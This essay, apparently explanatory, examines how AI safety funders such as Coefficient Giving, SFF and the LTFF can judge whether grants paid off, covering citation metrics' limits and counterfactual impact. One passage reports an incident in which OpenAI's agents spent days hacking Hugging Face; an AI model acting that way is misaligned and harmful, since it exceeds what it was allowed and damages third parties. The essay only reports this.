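# How to judge whether AI safety grants paid off when citations say little

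## What does an AI safety grant buy, and what would it mean for it to have paid off?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, in the worst case a catastrophe that kills or disempowers much of humanity. The work includes technical research, testing new models, law and policy, and courses and fellowships that bring people into the field, which funders call field-building or capacity-building. AI companies and governments pay for part of this work, and a handful of philanthropic funders pay for much of the rest through grants. These funders want to know whether their grants did any good. That is harder to estimate than the number of deaths averted by handing out malaria nets, because a safety grant often results in a forum post, a change of career or advice to a company, and the harm its funder hoped to prevent has never happened.

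### Who gives the money

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder of AI safety work. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) reports that the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. Its giving to all causes in 2025, including global health and animal welfare, was just over $1 billion (Berger, *2025 Letter from the CEO*, 2026). Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research (research on making AI systems pursue what their designers intend). Most of its grants are far smaller.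 The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest whose figures are often best guesses, lists 226 public grants in 2025 worth about $400 million, an average of roughly $1.8 million. That total is higher than Coefficient Giving's own, probably because the two counts cover different programmes.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in recommended grants, ranging from $15,950 to about $2 million. The post *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* lists 89 organisations and gives AI's share of the funding as 86%. SFF expects to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in 2026.

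The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) makes smaller grants of $5,000 to $200,000, mostly to individuals and new projects. The *AI safety funder bulletin* guesses that it gives about $3 million a year in total. Its managers Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, reporting on the eleven months to March 2024, list awards as small as $500, though, for a student's laptop. Governments also fund this work, and in July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute announced the Alignment Project, a £15 million research fund.

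More money for AI safety may be coming. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, tied the next wave of philanthropy to the stock-market listings of AI companies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has since listed. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. It is not yet clear how much of that will go to AI safety.

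### From money to hoped-for result

A grant's output is what the grantee directly produces, such as a paper, a post or a course. Its outcome is a later change that the output was meant to cause, such as a person entering the field or a company changing a practice. The final aim, for nearly all these funders, is to lower the chance of catastrophe.

In October 2023 the LTFF awarded Nicky Pochinkov a $71,695 stipend for twelve months of independent research on whether a language model's abilities can be separated into modules, and on how to model its goals. The results were to be posted on LessWrong, a forum where much AI safety research first appears. Those posts are the grant's output. Its outcome could be that another researcher builds on the work, a company adopts a method, or the grantee learns enough to join a safety team. Funders seldom state the outcome they hope for as plainly as in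 a $10,000 award to Scott Viteri for computing time, where the hope was a proof of concept strong enough that OpenAI or Anthropic would use the technique in its next large training run. A funder can check in an afternoon whether Pochinkov's posts exist. It may take years to find out whether they changed what anyone did, and the author may never know.

Grants to training programmes are mainly meant to develop people. MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for several months. SFF recommended $289,000 for it in 2025, and it is also among the biggest grantees of Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which gave away over $150 million that year. Asya Bergal, who works on that team, explains such grants by arguing that spending a little time to bring an equally talented friend into the field for a whole career may do more good than spending that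 time on research. The output is a cohort that has finished the programme, along with any papers its members wrote. The outcome is that some members who would not otherwise have taken up safety work do so, and do it well.

One career in Bergal's collection shows how hard it can be to credit a grant with such an outcome. Marius Hobbhahn received the book *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015 and later began a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for safety work. In 2022 he did safety research on the side with an LTFF grant. He then paused the doctorate, went through MATS in early 2023, and founded Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The LTFF, the funders of MATS and the funders of Apollo can all count him as a success. But he had been moving toward safety work for seven years before the first grant, so each funder's counterfactual impact (the difference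 between what happened and what would have happened without its funding) may be much smaller than the success.

An organisation that tests models and advises companies is closer to the decisions that matter. METR, a nonprofit, measures what new AI models can do on their own and advises developers on their safety policies. SFF recommended $548,000 for it in 2025, of which $428,000 was a pledge to match other donors' gifts. The recorded purpose is "general support", as it is for nearly every SFF grant, so the money helps fund all of METR's work rather than any particular report. The output is METR's evaluations, and the outcome would be a developer delaying a release, adding a safeguard or rewriting a policy.

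Coefficient Giving is committing more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a technical lab. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, recently helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigation is an output. If OpenAI now runs its agents more carefully, that is an outcome, but the incident itself gave the company strong reasons to do so, and an outsider would struggle to tell how much the investigation contributed.

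### An aim that nobody can observe

The final aim, beyond the outcome, is to make catastrophe less likely. Suppose that ten years of safety work lowered the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9%. That would be an enormous achievement, but it would be almost impossible to observe, because there would most likely be no catastrophe with or without the work. Detecting a difference of that size from frequencies alone, with 5% significance and 80% power, would require observing about 13,500 histories with the work and as many without it, and we have only one. Even a catastrophe would not show that the work had failed, because a 9% risk would have remained. Forecasters can estimate the risk before and after the work, but their estimates are opinions about a quantity nobody can measure. A single grant also accounts for only a small part of whatever the field achieves.

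Every evaluation relies on a proxy, something easier to observe that the evaluator believes goes along with lower risk. Examples include posts written, people who entered the field, safeguards that companies adopted, and even money spent. Coefficient Giving stresses that moving money is not its goal, but treats its rising grant totals as a proxy for the number of good opportunities its staff are finding. Posts are easy to count but only distantly connected to lower risk. A company's decision not to release a dangerous model would be much more closely connected, but such decisions are rare, often confidential, and have many causes.

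A stand-in for benefit, such as a count of publications or users, can also rise when a grant does harm. The LTFF paid $40,000 to help Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid turn forum posts into an academic publication. The posts described a way to steer a language model by adding to its internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Wide uptake of the technique would count as a success by either measure. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, better steering could also make models more profitable and speed up the development of more capable ones. Zhang guesses that the fund was right to make the grant. When a LessWrong commenter asked the fund's managers for assurance that they would not support work that does net harm, they replied that they could give no strong assurance. Beyond the usual worry that a grant achieved nothing, an evaluator who measures a large effect may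 still not know whether it was good.

### What an evaluator may be asking

Asking whether a grant paid off may mean asking whether the grantee did the work, whether the work was good, whether it changed anything, whether the change was worth the money, or whether the decision to fund it was sound given what the funder knew at the time. People often confuse these questions. A set of LTFF grants from 2023 shows how much the answers can differ.

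The grants went to independent researchers working on sparse autoencoders. A language model holds information as long lists of numbers that people cannot read directly. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. The hope is that each entry matches a concept a person can recognise. The LTFF gave Hoagy Cunningham $35,923, in part to draft a paper on the method, and Logan Smith $40,000 to pursue it further. They published their work, so they did what the fund had paid for.

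People already disagree about whether the work was good. A team at Anthropic published very similar research around the same time, and it drew far more attention. Zhang, who says he is not an expert in the field, considers the work on sparse autoencoders by both the independent researchers and Anthropic among the most meaningful advances in AI safety of 2023. A senior figure in technical AI safety read an early draft of that judgement and strongly contested it. This person thought the Anthropic research was much more valuable because it contained enough evidence to make the method worth extending, while the independent research did not. Zhang found the argument plausible but not overwhelming, and said he lacked the expertise to settle it.

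The overlap matters even more for whether the grants changed anything. If Anthropic was going to publish the method anyway, the field would have had it within weeks, and the research value of the grants is only what the independent version added. But Zhang believes Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers the LTFF funded to continue this work. If so, the grants may have achieved little as research funding but a good deal as training, provided Anthropic would not have found equally good people without them.

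The two grants together cost only about $76,000. People who agree on everything the grantees did could still disagree about whether that money was well spent. Someone who credits the grants with bringing even one able researcher into the field a year early could call them a bargain. Someone who thinks that Anthropic's paper made the independent one redundant, and that the independent researchers would have joined a safety team anyway, would say the fund got almost nothing.

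Whether the fund decided well depends on when the managers decided and what they had read by then, not on how things turned out. The awards are dated October 2023, the month Anthropic's paper appeared. If the managers decided before they could have known of the paper, they backed capable people with a promising idea at a modest price, and the overlap was bad luck. If they decided afterwards, they should have asked what a few independent researchers could add to the work of a well-resourced team.

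Good funding decisions in this field often produce no good result. Suppose a fund makes ten grants of $70,000, each with a one-in-ten chance of a result that the fund would value at $2 million. Each grant is worth $200,000 on average, almost three times its cost, so the fund should make all ten. Yet about 35% of the time all ten will fail (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times), and a reviewer who looked only at results would then conclude that the fund's managers had poor judgement. With thirty such grants, the chance that all of them fail drops to about 4%. A single failure is therefore very weak evidence of a bad decision, but a long run of failures is much stronger evidence of poor judgement.

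The LTFF deliberately makes bets of roughly this kind. It leans towards funding a project when one manager is very excited and the others are neutral, because it believes one person's strong enthusiasm is a better sign of a rare large success than mild agreement is. In one case, the manager in charge of a $99,330 grant for websites and other shared infrastructure strongly supported it, but two other managers who had looked at it closely were not convinced that it met the fund's standard. The grant went to a vote and passed.

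Anyone judging such decisions later needs to know what the funder expected. SFF's method leaves an unusually good record of this, because each evaluator enters a numerical estimate of how much good additional money would do at each applicant, and software combines the estimates into recommended amounts. These judgements can differ widely before any results are in. In 2025 the evaluators on SFF's main track recommended $46,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, while those on a separate track concerned with freedom recommended $1,561,000. The tracks' different briefs may explain part of this 34-fold gap, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

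Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations to make grants faster, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. It approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman twelve days after the first conversation. It argues that transformative AI may be only a few years away, and that organisations can do more with money now than with the same money in two years. That may well be right, but a shorter investigation probably leaves less of a written record of what the grantmaker expected and how confident they were, and nobody can reconstruct those expectations reliably once the results are known.

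## Why do citation counts, the usual yardstick for research funding, work poorly here?

Government research agencies face a milder version of the difficulty AI safety funders have. They want better medicine or a richer economy, but a grant for laboratory work is a long way from either. Most of them therefore use bibliometrics as a proxy, counting how many papers their grantees publish and how often other papers cite them. The method is inexpensive and well developed, and an AI safety funder could adopt it immediately.

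### The usual method

The evaluator first has to find out which papers a grant paid for. Agencies usually give each award a code and ask authors to quote it in their acknowledgements. Databases such as Scopus and Web of Science copy those codes into a searchable field. In *An FWCI decomposition of Science Foundation Ireland funding*, Ó Colgáin (2026) searched Scopus for the codes of 148 Investigator Awards from 2012 to 2016, which typically went to senior academics in Ireland and were worth about €210 million in total. The search found 3,243 original papers, or about 22 per award.

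The evaluator then counts the citations each paper receives within a fixed window. Scopus uses the year of publication and the three years after it. Raw counts are hard to compare, because cell biologists cite far more than mathematicians do and older papers have had longer to collect citations. So the evaluator divides each count by the average for similar papers. Scopus calls its version field-weighted citation impact (FWCI):

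FWCI = citations the paper received ÷ world average for papers of the same field, year and type

If a journal belongs to several fields, Scopus works out a score for each and averages them. A score of 1 means the paper received the average number of citations for papers of its kind.

Suppose a grant of $180,000 leads to three papers, all published in 2022:

| Paper | Citations in the window | Average for similar papers | Score |
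|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning conference paper | 60 | 20 | 3.0 |
| Policy article | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Philosophy article | 3 | 3 | 1.0 |

The mean score is 1.5, so the grant's papers scored 50% above the world average. The evaluator can also include cost. This grant cost $60,000 per paper, and its summed scores show that each $100,000 produced as many citations as 2.5 average papers. The Irish awards cost at most about €65,000 per paper, and probably somewhat less, because the search will have missed some papers.

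The word "average" is misleading here because a few papers collect a great many citations and most collect few, which puts the mean well above the typical paper's score. Citation scores roughly follow a lognormal distribution, so their logarithms follow a bell curve. If that curve has mean μ and variance σ², the median score is e^μ and the mean score is e^(μ + σ²/2). Setting the world mean to 1 makes μ equal −σ²/2. With σ² at about 1.3, a common estimate, the median paper scores only 0.52, and a paper with a score of 1 scores higher than about 72% of its peers. The Irish papers had a mean of 1.43 but a median of 0.93.

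The agency's mean of 1.43 is below the 1.54 average for British research as a whole, though it looks good on its own. Nobody has worked out the equivalent average for Ireland, so Ó Colgáin cannot tell how much of the score comes from the agency's choice of projects and how much from Irish research in general. A more basic problem is that citation counts cannot show what would have happened without the research, as Ochiai and Matsuo (2025) point out in *A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact*. The next section covers that question.

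### How the choice of indicator changes the verdict

Even for ordinary academic grants, evaluators who use different indicators can reach opposite conclusions. In *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) linked 8,715 education awards that the US National Science Foundation made between 1990 and 2020 to 84,519 publications by the researchers who led those awards. They compared researchers who had already won their first award with researchers who would win one later. That is better than a comparison with people who never won one, though the two groups may still have differed in how ready they were for a grant.

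Researchers in all four of the agency's education divisions published more after an award. Their average citations per paper fell by between 9 and 15, and the fall was statistically significant in three of the four divisions. They also published in less-cited journals. Whether the grants look successful therefore depends on whether an agency counts papers or average citations.

Neither conclusion is reliable. Suppose a researcher used to publish two papers a year with 30 citations each and now publishes three with 25 each. The average per paper has fallen by 5, but total citations have risen from 60 to 75. Gao and colleagues did not include total citations among their main outcomes, so their results cannot rule this out. They also point out that much education research is for teachers and colleges, who may use a finding without writing a paper that cites it. The same applies to AI safety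 research meant for engineers at AI companies or officials drafting laws.

One response is to count more kinds of use. *Funding the Frontier* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that links 7 million grants to 140 million papers, 160 million patents, 800,000 clinical trials, 10.9 million policy documents and 5.8 million news items. The tool counts papers, patents and trials that acknowledge a grant as its direct outcomes, and patents, trials, policy documents and news items that cite one of its papers as broader impact. It also compares a funder with the rest of the world. If 10% of a funder's grants led to a policy citation, compared with 4% of all grants, the funder would score 2.5 for policy.

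In one demonstration, experts used the tool to look at grants for data visualisation research, and the leading country depended on the measure. Grants from China produced more papers each than grants from most other countries, but not substantially more "hit" papers, meaning those among the most cited (for example, the top 5%) in their field and year. British grants did best on a measure of disruption, which is high when later papers cite the work without citing the older work it built on.

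Policy citations can miss the influence of AI governance grants, because this tool links a grant to a policy document only if the document cites a paper that acknowledges the grant. If a grantee briefs a minister, or writes a memo that a company follows, the tool records nothing. Wang and colleagues also limited their analysis to documents published between 2000 and 2021, before most of the money for AI safety arrived, and their policy and news sources are mostly in English.

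How a measure treats exceptional successes matters just as much. Sajindra and Ó Colgáin (2026), in *Tracking High-Impact Researchers Through Highly Cited Tails*, studied 352 researchers who won awards from Ireland's Frontiers for the Future programme between 2020 and 2025. They counted each researcher's papers among the most cited 10% of Irish-led papers in a subject category. About a quarter of all papers qualified, because most journals belong to several categories. Yet in every year from 2022 to 2025, the median award-winner had no such paper, and only about a third of active award-winners had any. The results for early- and mid-career grants from the European Research Council were only a little better.

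The median grantee is the wrong measure of an AI safety programme. In the earlier example of ten long-shot grants, the median grant achieves nothing, yet the fund is right to make all ten. Sajindra and Ó Colgáin conclude that funders should use the median because, they argue, any large enough programme will produce a few stars, and agencies like to advertise them. The worry about cherry-picking is fair, but a funder can prevent it by adding up the results of every grant, including the failures, which still counts the rare successes.

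Their evidence against the awards is also weaker than it looks. They compared award winners with researchers who were in the ranking because they had a highly cited paper, so the ranked group was bound to look better. The fair comparison, discussed in a later section, is with researchers who applied and were turned down.

### Whether citations measure quality

Researchers who study citations generally treat them as a measure of attention, which is somewhat related to quality. Ó Colgáin cites evidence from the UK's Research Excellence Framework, a national exercise in which panels of academics grade research. Papers with more citations for their field tended to get higher grades in every subject, and the link was stronger in the sciences than in the humanities. This supports using citations to compare large groups of scientific papers, but it is much weaker support for using them to judge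 which of two papers is better.

Two statements have shaped how universities and funders use citation metrics. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), from 2012, mainly opposes using journal metrics, such as the impact factor, to judge individual papers and researchers. The Leiden Manifesto, published in *Nature* in 2015 by Diana Hicks and colleagues, sets out ten principles for using research metrics. It asks evaluators to use numbers to support expert judgement, and to measure researchers against the mission of their institution or group. A later European agreement, from the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment, also relies primarily on peer review, supported by numbers.

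The Leiden principle about missions applies to AI safety. If a grant was meant to help a company detect deception in its models, the number of academics who cited the work is at best indirect evidence of whether the grant succeeded.

Peer review has serious faults too, though. Sajindra and Ó Colgáin list low agreement between reviewers, bias towards famous institutions, resistance to new ideas and high cost. They show that researchers who wrote more than one highly cited paper in 2022 tended to keep doing so, and suggest that agencies screen applicants on this record before peer review. But this shows only that past citations predict future citations, so it would not persuade a funder who doubts that citations track what it wants.

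### Where the method fails for AI safety grants

Much AI safety work never enters citation databases. An early bibliometric survey, *AI safety* (2020), found relatively little in Web of Science and much more in Google Scholar, where the quality varied widely. The field has grown a great deal since, but the problem remains. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed research, leaves out LessWrong, its sister site the AI Alignment Forum, and arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review or instead of it. Its authors acknowledge that safety research often appears first on arXiv.

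Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, met the same problem when they compared research from five AI companies and six American universities. They started with OpenAlex, a large open database of papers, but it contained no papers from Anthropic. They had to collect research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites and look up citation counts on Google Scholar. They left out system cards, the documents in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. Outside evaluators' findings often appear in system cards, so a funder who counted citations this way would miss some of an evaluator's most important work.

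Nobody seems to have measured how much of the field lies outside the databases. The nearest figure comes from *SafetyPrompts* (2024), a review of 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models. Twenty-eight of the datasets had only an arXiv preprint and four had only a blog post, so about 22% had not been through traditional peer review. The share is probably higher for theoretical work on alignment and for the independent researchers whom the LTFF supports, because conferences readily accept datasets. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often forum posts later become papers either, so a funder cannot tell whether citations miss a post's influence entirely or only reflect it a year or two late.

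Even when a paper is in the database, the link to the grant is often missing. Ireland's agency issues formal codes to professors who are used to quoting them, yet Ó Colgáin found many errors. Most papers from award 14/IA/2508 appear in Scopus under 14/1A/2508, with a 1 in place of the I. Some authors quoted the code correctly, but Scopus did not copy it into the searchable field. Four awards had no traceable paper, possibly because the authors never mentioned them.

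AI safety grants are much harder to link to papers. SFF's general-support grants aren't tied to particular papers. A researcher may write a paper while on an LTFF stipend, finish it at MATS and publish it after joining a company, and it is hard to predict which of these the acknowledgements will mention. Missing one paper can change the result substantially. In the worked example, leaving out the machine-learning paper halves the grant's mean score from 1.5 to 0.75. If a paper's acknowledgements list three funders, each may count the whole paper as its own result.

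Some of the most valuable safety work may never be published. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) found 80 safety papers from three leading companies between January 2022 and July 2024. It suggests that companies hold other work back because publishing can help competitors and because staff may prefer to spend their time on something other than writing papers. Strauss and colleagues likewise report that companies increasingly keep findings internal. Philanthropic funders rarely pay for this work directly, but they do pay to train people who go on to do it. If a former grantee improves how a company monitors its AI agents without publishing the work, the grant has worked very well but produced no citations.

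AI safety is also a small field in which people know and cite each other. Scopus's score counts self-citations, and Sajindra and Ó Colgáin expect these, along with citations traded between friends, to matter most where totals are small. In the worked example, three extra citations from colleagues would raise the machine-learning paper's score only from 3.0 to 3.15, but would raise the policy article's from 0.5 to about 0.88. Many of the papers that cite Coefficient Giving's grantees are probably by its other grantees.

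Those citations can still be useful evidence. A grant meant to help other safety researchers has succeeded if they use the work, whoever funds them. But the count doesn't show whether they used the work or only mentioned it, so the evaluator has to read the citing papers.

Citation windows are also too long to guide funding decisions. If a funder makes a grant in 2024 and the paper comes out in 2025, Scopus counts the paper's citations until the end of 2028. Ó Colgáin collected the Irish data in January 2026, about ten years after the last award. By the time the citation scores for its 2024 grants are final, Coefficient Giving will probably have committed many times that amount in new grants.

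Early citation counts may miss valuable research on problems that AI systems do not have yet. They could still help, because machine-learning papers collect citations quickly, and Sajindra and Ó Colgáin argue that papers which are not highly cited early are unlikely to be later. They cite an estimate that only about 0.01% of papers are "sleeping beauties" that become influential long after publication, but that figure comes from science in general and may be too low for research on future AI problems. In their example from physics, Gregory Horndeski wrote down a theory of gravity in 1974 and left the field, and other physicists rediscovered it in 2011, after the subject had become fashionable. Research on controlling AI systems more capable than today's could also go unnoticed for decades, and few funders can wait that long to judge a grant.

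It is also unclear which papers an AI safety paper should be compared with. Databases usually assign a paper the field of its journal, which works badly for computer science, where conferences matter more than journals. In each year of their data, Sajindra and Ó Colgáin had about 700 conference papers, largely from computer science, that matched no field, so they had to ask an AI assistant to suggest fields and check its suggestions by hand. A forum post has no journal to determine its field, and a paper on AI treaties could belong to law, political science or computer science.

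A grant's score can depend on which field the database assigns to each paper. If the database put the machine-learning paper in a category where similar papers average 40 citations, the paper's score would fall from 3.0 to 1.5 and the grant's mean from 1.5 to 1.0, with no change in the research.

Comparing safety work with machine learning as a whole raises a different problem, because the most cited work in machine learning is often the work that makes models more capable. Ochiai and Matsuo tried to estimate how much the rise of a topic changes research at the main AI conferences, and put the effect of deep learning at 3.1 times that of interpretability, the study of how models reach their outputs. The estimate is shaky, since in most of the fields they tested for deep learning, papers on the topic and other papers were already following different trends beforehand. Even if the estimate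 is right, it is a poor reason for a safety funder to prefer deep learning to interpretability, and a funder that rewarded citations would push its grantees that way.

Standard evaluations also tend to leave out grants meant to develop people rather than produce research. Gao and colleagues excluded fellowships because they serve different purposes from research grants. They also excluded awards to industry, schools and other non-academic organisations, whose outputs and reasons for publishing differ from those of universities. These exclusions make sense for a study of academic research, but they would remove much of MATS, most of the LTFF and all of METR from a study of AI safety funding. Founding Apollo is probably Marius Hobbhahn's most important work so far, but it would barely show in a citation count for the grant he received in 2022.

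Individual safety grants also produce too few papers to judge by citations. University College Cork advises using FWCI only for institutions with thousands of publications. In Ó Colgáin's simulations, the mean for an award with 46 papers still tends to fall as much as 10% below the true average, because a small sample often contains none of the rare, highly cited papers. If citation scores have the spread described earlier, the mean of three papers picked at random has a standard deviation of about 0.94, almost as large as the world average of 1. It would take roughly 60 papers to distinguish a portfolio with a true average of 1.4 from one with a true average of 1. Coefficient Giving's grants could produce that many papers together, but a single $36,000 stipend could not.

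Finally, researchers respond to what funders count. Those whose next grant depends on papers can split one result into three, or choose popular topics. Sajindra and Ó Colgáin note that their own method may slightly favour papers in obscure subfields, where it takes few citations to reach the top 10%. In AI safety, the easiest way to raise a score may be to stop writing frank forum posts about uncertain ideas and write conference papers on fashionable methods instead. Some funders might welcome part of that change, since conference papers get more scrutiny, but their choice of measure would be changing what the field works on and publishes.

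### Grants for which citations still help

Citations still have some use for AI safety. Grants to university researchers produce papers. Ó Colgáin looked for papers from about 150 Irish awards and found traces of at least one for all but four. Academic safety research is now a sizeable literature. Strauss and colleagues found 795 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI with an author at one of the six universities they studied, dating from January 2020 to March 2025. Training programmes such as MATS also list the papers and citations of people they trained among their results.

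Citation counts are also cheap. Ó Colgáin, working alone from a database, assessed €210 million of spending, while having experts carefully review 3,243 papers would have been very expensive. Counts are also hard to bias, because a funder can choose the indicator before the research starts and anyone can repeat the calculation afterwards. Sajindra and Ó Colgáin contrast this with case studies, in which grantees and agencies can decide what counts as success once they know what happened. This argument may be even stronger in AI safety than in Ireland, because funders, grantees and evaluators often know each other socially, and it is easier to report a disappointing number than a poor opinion of a friend's work.

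Citations are most informative for technical machine-learning research at universities and similar laboratories, where the intended output is a published paper and the intended users are other researchers. They also work well for datasets, benchmarks and software, because people who use these normally cite them. Researchers who cite a benchmark have usually run it, but they may cite a theoretical paper only as a courtesy in the introduction.

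A funder can avoid several of the faults above for these grants with modest effort. Google Scholar covers preprints, and Strauss and colleagues found citation counts there for all but 43 of their papers. Instead of using a database's field average, an evaluator can pick 20 or 30 papers on the same topic from the same few months and rank the grantee's paper among them. This also allows a first look after about a year instead of four. The evaluator can remove self-citations, divide credit for papers with many authors as Strauss and colleagues did, and report the total and the best result alongside the median, so that nobody can choose the most flattering number later.

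A lack of citations can also be useful evidence if the funder expected some. If a university group received three years of funding for machine-learning research and nobody outside the group has cited any of it, the funder should ask what went wrong before renewing the grant. But if someone received a six-month stipend to learn about the field, the funder should have expected no citations.

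## How can a funder tell what would have happened without the grant?

Records of posts and jobs have the same gap as citation counts, because they cover only the world in which the funder made the grant. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, writes counterfactual impact as a subtraction, which for a grant becomes:

counterfactual impact = value of the world with the grant − value of the world without the grant

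Nobody can observe what would have happened without the grant, so the funder has to estimate it, allowing for how other people would have reacted. Halstead (2018), in *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, warns against assuming that everyone else would have acted the same way if one organisation had not been involved. In his example, the Against Malaria Foundation commits $1 million to a distribution of bed nets. If it had not contributed, DFID, then the British government's aid department, would have paid for $500,000 of nets. The charity's impact is its own $1 million, minus the $500,000 DFID would have contributed, plus the good DFID did with that money elsewhere. Sempere supposes that DFID's other spending did half as much good per dollar, which makes the charity's impact $750,000 worth of nets.

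### Four ways a grant can matter less than it seems

When another funder would have paid, as with DFID's spare $500,000, a grant still does some good because it frees that funder's money. How much good depends on what that funder does with it. Funders call money that can replace other money fungible.

How often another funder would have stepped in depends on the project. Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, thinks that Coefficient Giving probably supplies well over half of the field's philanthropic money, and reports that it does not fund certain broad groups of projects. Projects in those groups have few other possible funders, while a project that Coefficient Giving likes may have an obvious one. Even then, another grant is not certain, because only 30 to 60 people make AI safety grants and they leave promising proposals unfunded for lack of time. A funder can often find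 out by asking the others whether they had received the application and what they planned to do with it. Their answers are much more reliable in the month of the grant than three years later.

The grantee might also have done the work unpaid. When MATS asked its scholars of winter 2023–24 what they might have done without the programme, 24% mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor. If a grantee would have worked 15 hours a week in the evenings and now works 40, the grant added 25 hours a week, plus whatever she gains from working without interruption. The best evidence of what she would have done without the grant is what she was doing before it and whether she carried on after it ended.

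Without the grant, someone else might have done the work. Sempere gives the example of calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented at about the same time, so the absence of either one would have made little difference. In AI safety, the LTFF funded work on sparse autoencoders that overlapped with Anthropic's. An evaluator can look for parallel projects that began before the grantee published, but will miss some because researchers often drop a project when someone else gets the result first.

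Finally, the grant may only have made the work happen sooner. This is probably the most common case for able and motivated people. A staff member of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, wrote in reply to Joey's *Triple counting impact in EA* (2018) that the organisation usually assumes a person would have made the same career change eventually, and that its advice sped up the change by six months to four years.

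### What the months gained are worth

If a grant makes a research result arrive six months early, the grant should get credit for what people do with the result during those six months. Suppose a monitoring tool prevents $10,000 of damage a month once companies use it. Getting it six months early is worth $60,000, even if companies go on using it for ten years, because without the grant they would have had it six months later.

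Much AI safety research has to be ready before a particular kind of AI system arrives. Suppose a safeguard is worth $300,000 if it exists when companies deploy such a system and nothing otherwise, and that the chance of deployment is 3% each month. If the safeguard comes six months early, there is about a 17% chance (1 − 0.97⁶) that deployment falls within those six months, when the safeguard would otherwise have been missing, so the six months are worth about $50,000. A full year would be worth about $92,000, because the chance rises to 31%. People who expect powerful AI soon should therefore value the same months more highly than people who expect it late.

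When a grant lets a researcher start her career earlier, the time gained is worth more than it first appears. Suppose she contributes 1 unit of work in her first year, 2 in her second, 3 in her third and 4 in every later year, and that her work stops mattering five years from now. She contributes 14 units if she starts today and 10 if she starts a year from now. Starting a year earlier adds 4 units, as much as a year of experienced work. If her work matters for thirty years, the gain is still 4 units, but out of 114. An evaluator who expects her work to matter for five years could credit the grant with 29% of her total contribution, and one who expects thirty could credit it with less than 4%.

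The evaluator should subtract from the grant's value whatever the grantee would have achieved that year without it. Marius Hobbhahn paused his doctorate to attend MATS, and for some people, finishing the doctorate would have made every later year more productive.

For a single grant, the funder can assign a different probability to each of the four possibilities. The funder measures value in dollars of its own usual grants, so a $70,000 stipend for work on the safeguard above, for example, is worth making if it adds more than $70,000 in value.

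| Without the grant | Probability | Value the grant adds in that case |
|---|---|---|
| Another funder would have paid, and its spare money does half as much good | 30% | $35,000 |
| The grantee would have done the same work unpaid | 15% | $0 |
| Another researcher would have done it, and is now free for other work | 15% | $20,000 |
| The grantee would have done it a year later | 20% | $92,000 |
| Nobody would have done it | 20% | $300,000 |

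The weighted average is about $92,000, so the grant is reasonable, although it adds less than a third of what the safeguard is worth. But if the funder moves 15 percentage points of probability from the last row to the first, the average falls to about $52,000 and the grant no longer looks worthwhile. Two sensible people could easily differ by that much. They can still use the table to see which probability to argue about, and in this case a call to the other funder would do much to settle it.

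### When a new hire takes someone else's place

Funders often count the people they trained who now have jobs in AI safety. To judge whether a placement added anything, a funder has to ask whether the person would have found such a job without the grant, and whether the employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good. If the answer to either is yes, the grant added little or nothing. The second case is called displacement.

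Suppose a person does work worth 100 a year in a job, the runner-up would have done work worth 80, and the person had a 60% chance of getting the job without the grant. The grant then adds 0.4 × (100 − 80) = 8 a year. If the employer would have left the post empty, the grant adds 0.4 × 100 = 40 a year. The estimate therefore changes by a factor of five depending on whether the employer would have hired the runner-up, and programme participants cannot tell the funder this because they rarely know who else applied.

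If the runner-up takes another safety job, she may push out that employer's second choice, who may do the same to someone else. The chain ends when somebody either fills a post that would have stood empty or leaves the field. In a field that lacks people, it usually ends with a filled post, so training one more person adds nearly a whole worker. If posts are scarce instead, someone usually leaves, and the training adds only the difference between the newcomer and the person who left.

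The difference between the person hired and the runner-up depends on how unequal the applicants are. One organisation in a 2026 interview study, *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next*, received 670 applications for a single post. If ability follows an exponential distribution, in which very able people are rare but not extremely so, the best of 670 applicants is on average about 7.1 times as good as the average one and the runner-up about 6.1 times. Hiring the best then adds only about 14% of what that person produces. If the distribution has a heavier tail, with the share of people above any level inversely proportional to the square of that level, the best applicant produces on average twice as much as the runner-up, and hiring the best adds half of what that person produces. Both figures assume that employers can tell who is best. Żurek notes that even the best assessment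 methods correlate only moderately with job performance, which narrows the real gap between the person hired and the person rejected.

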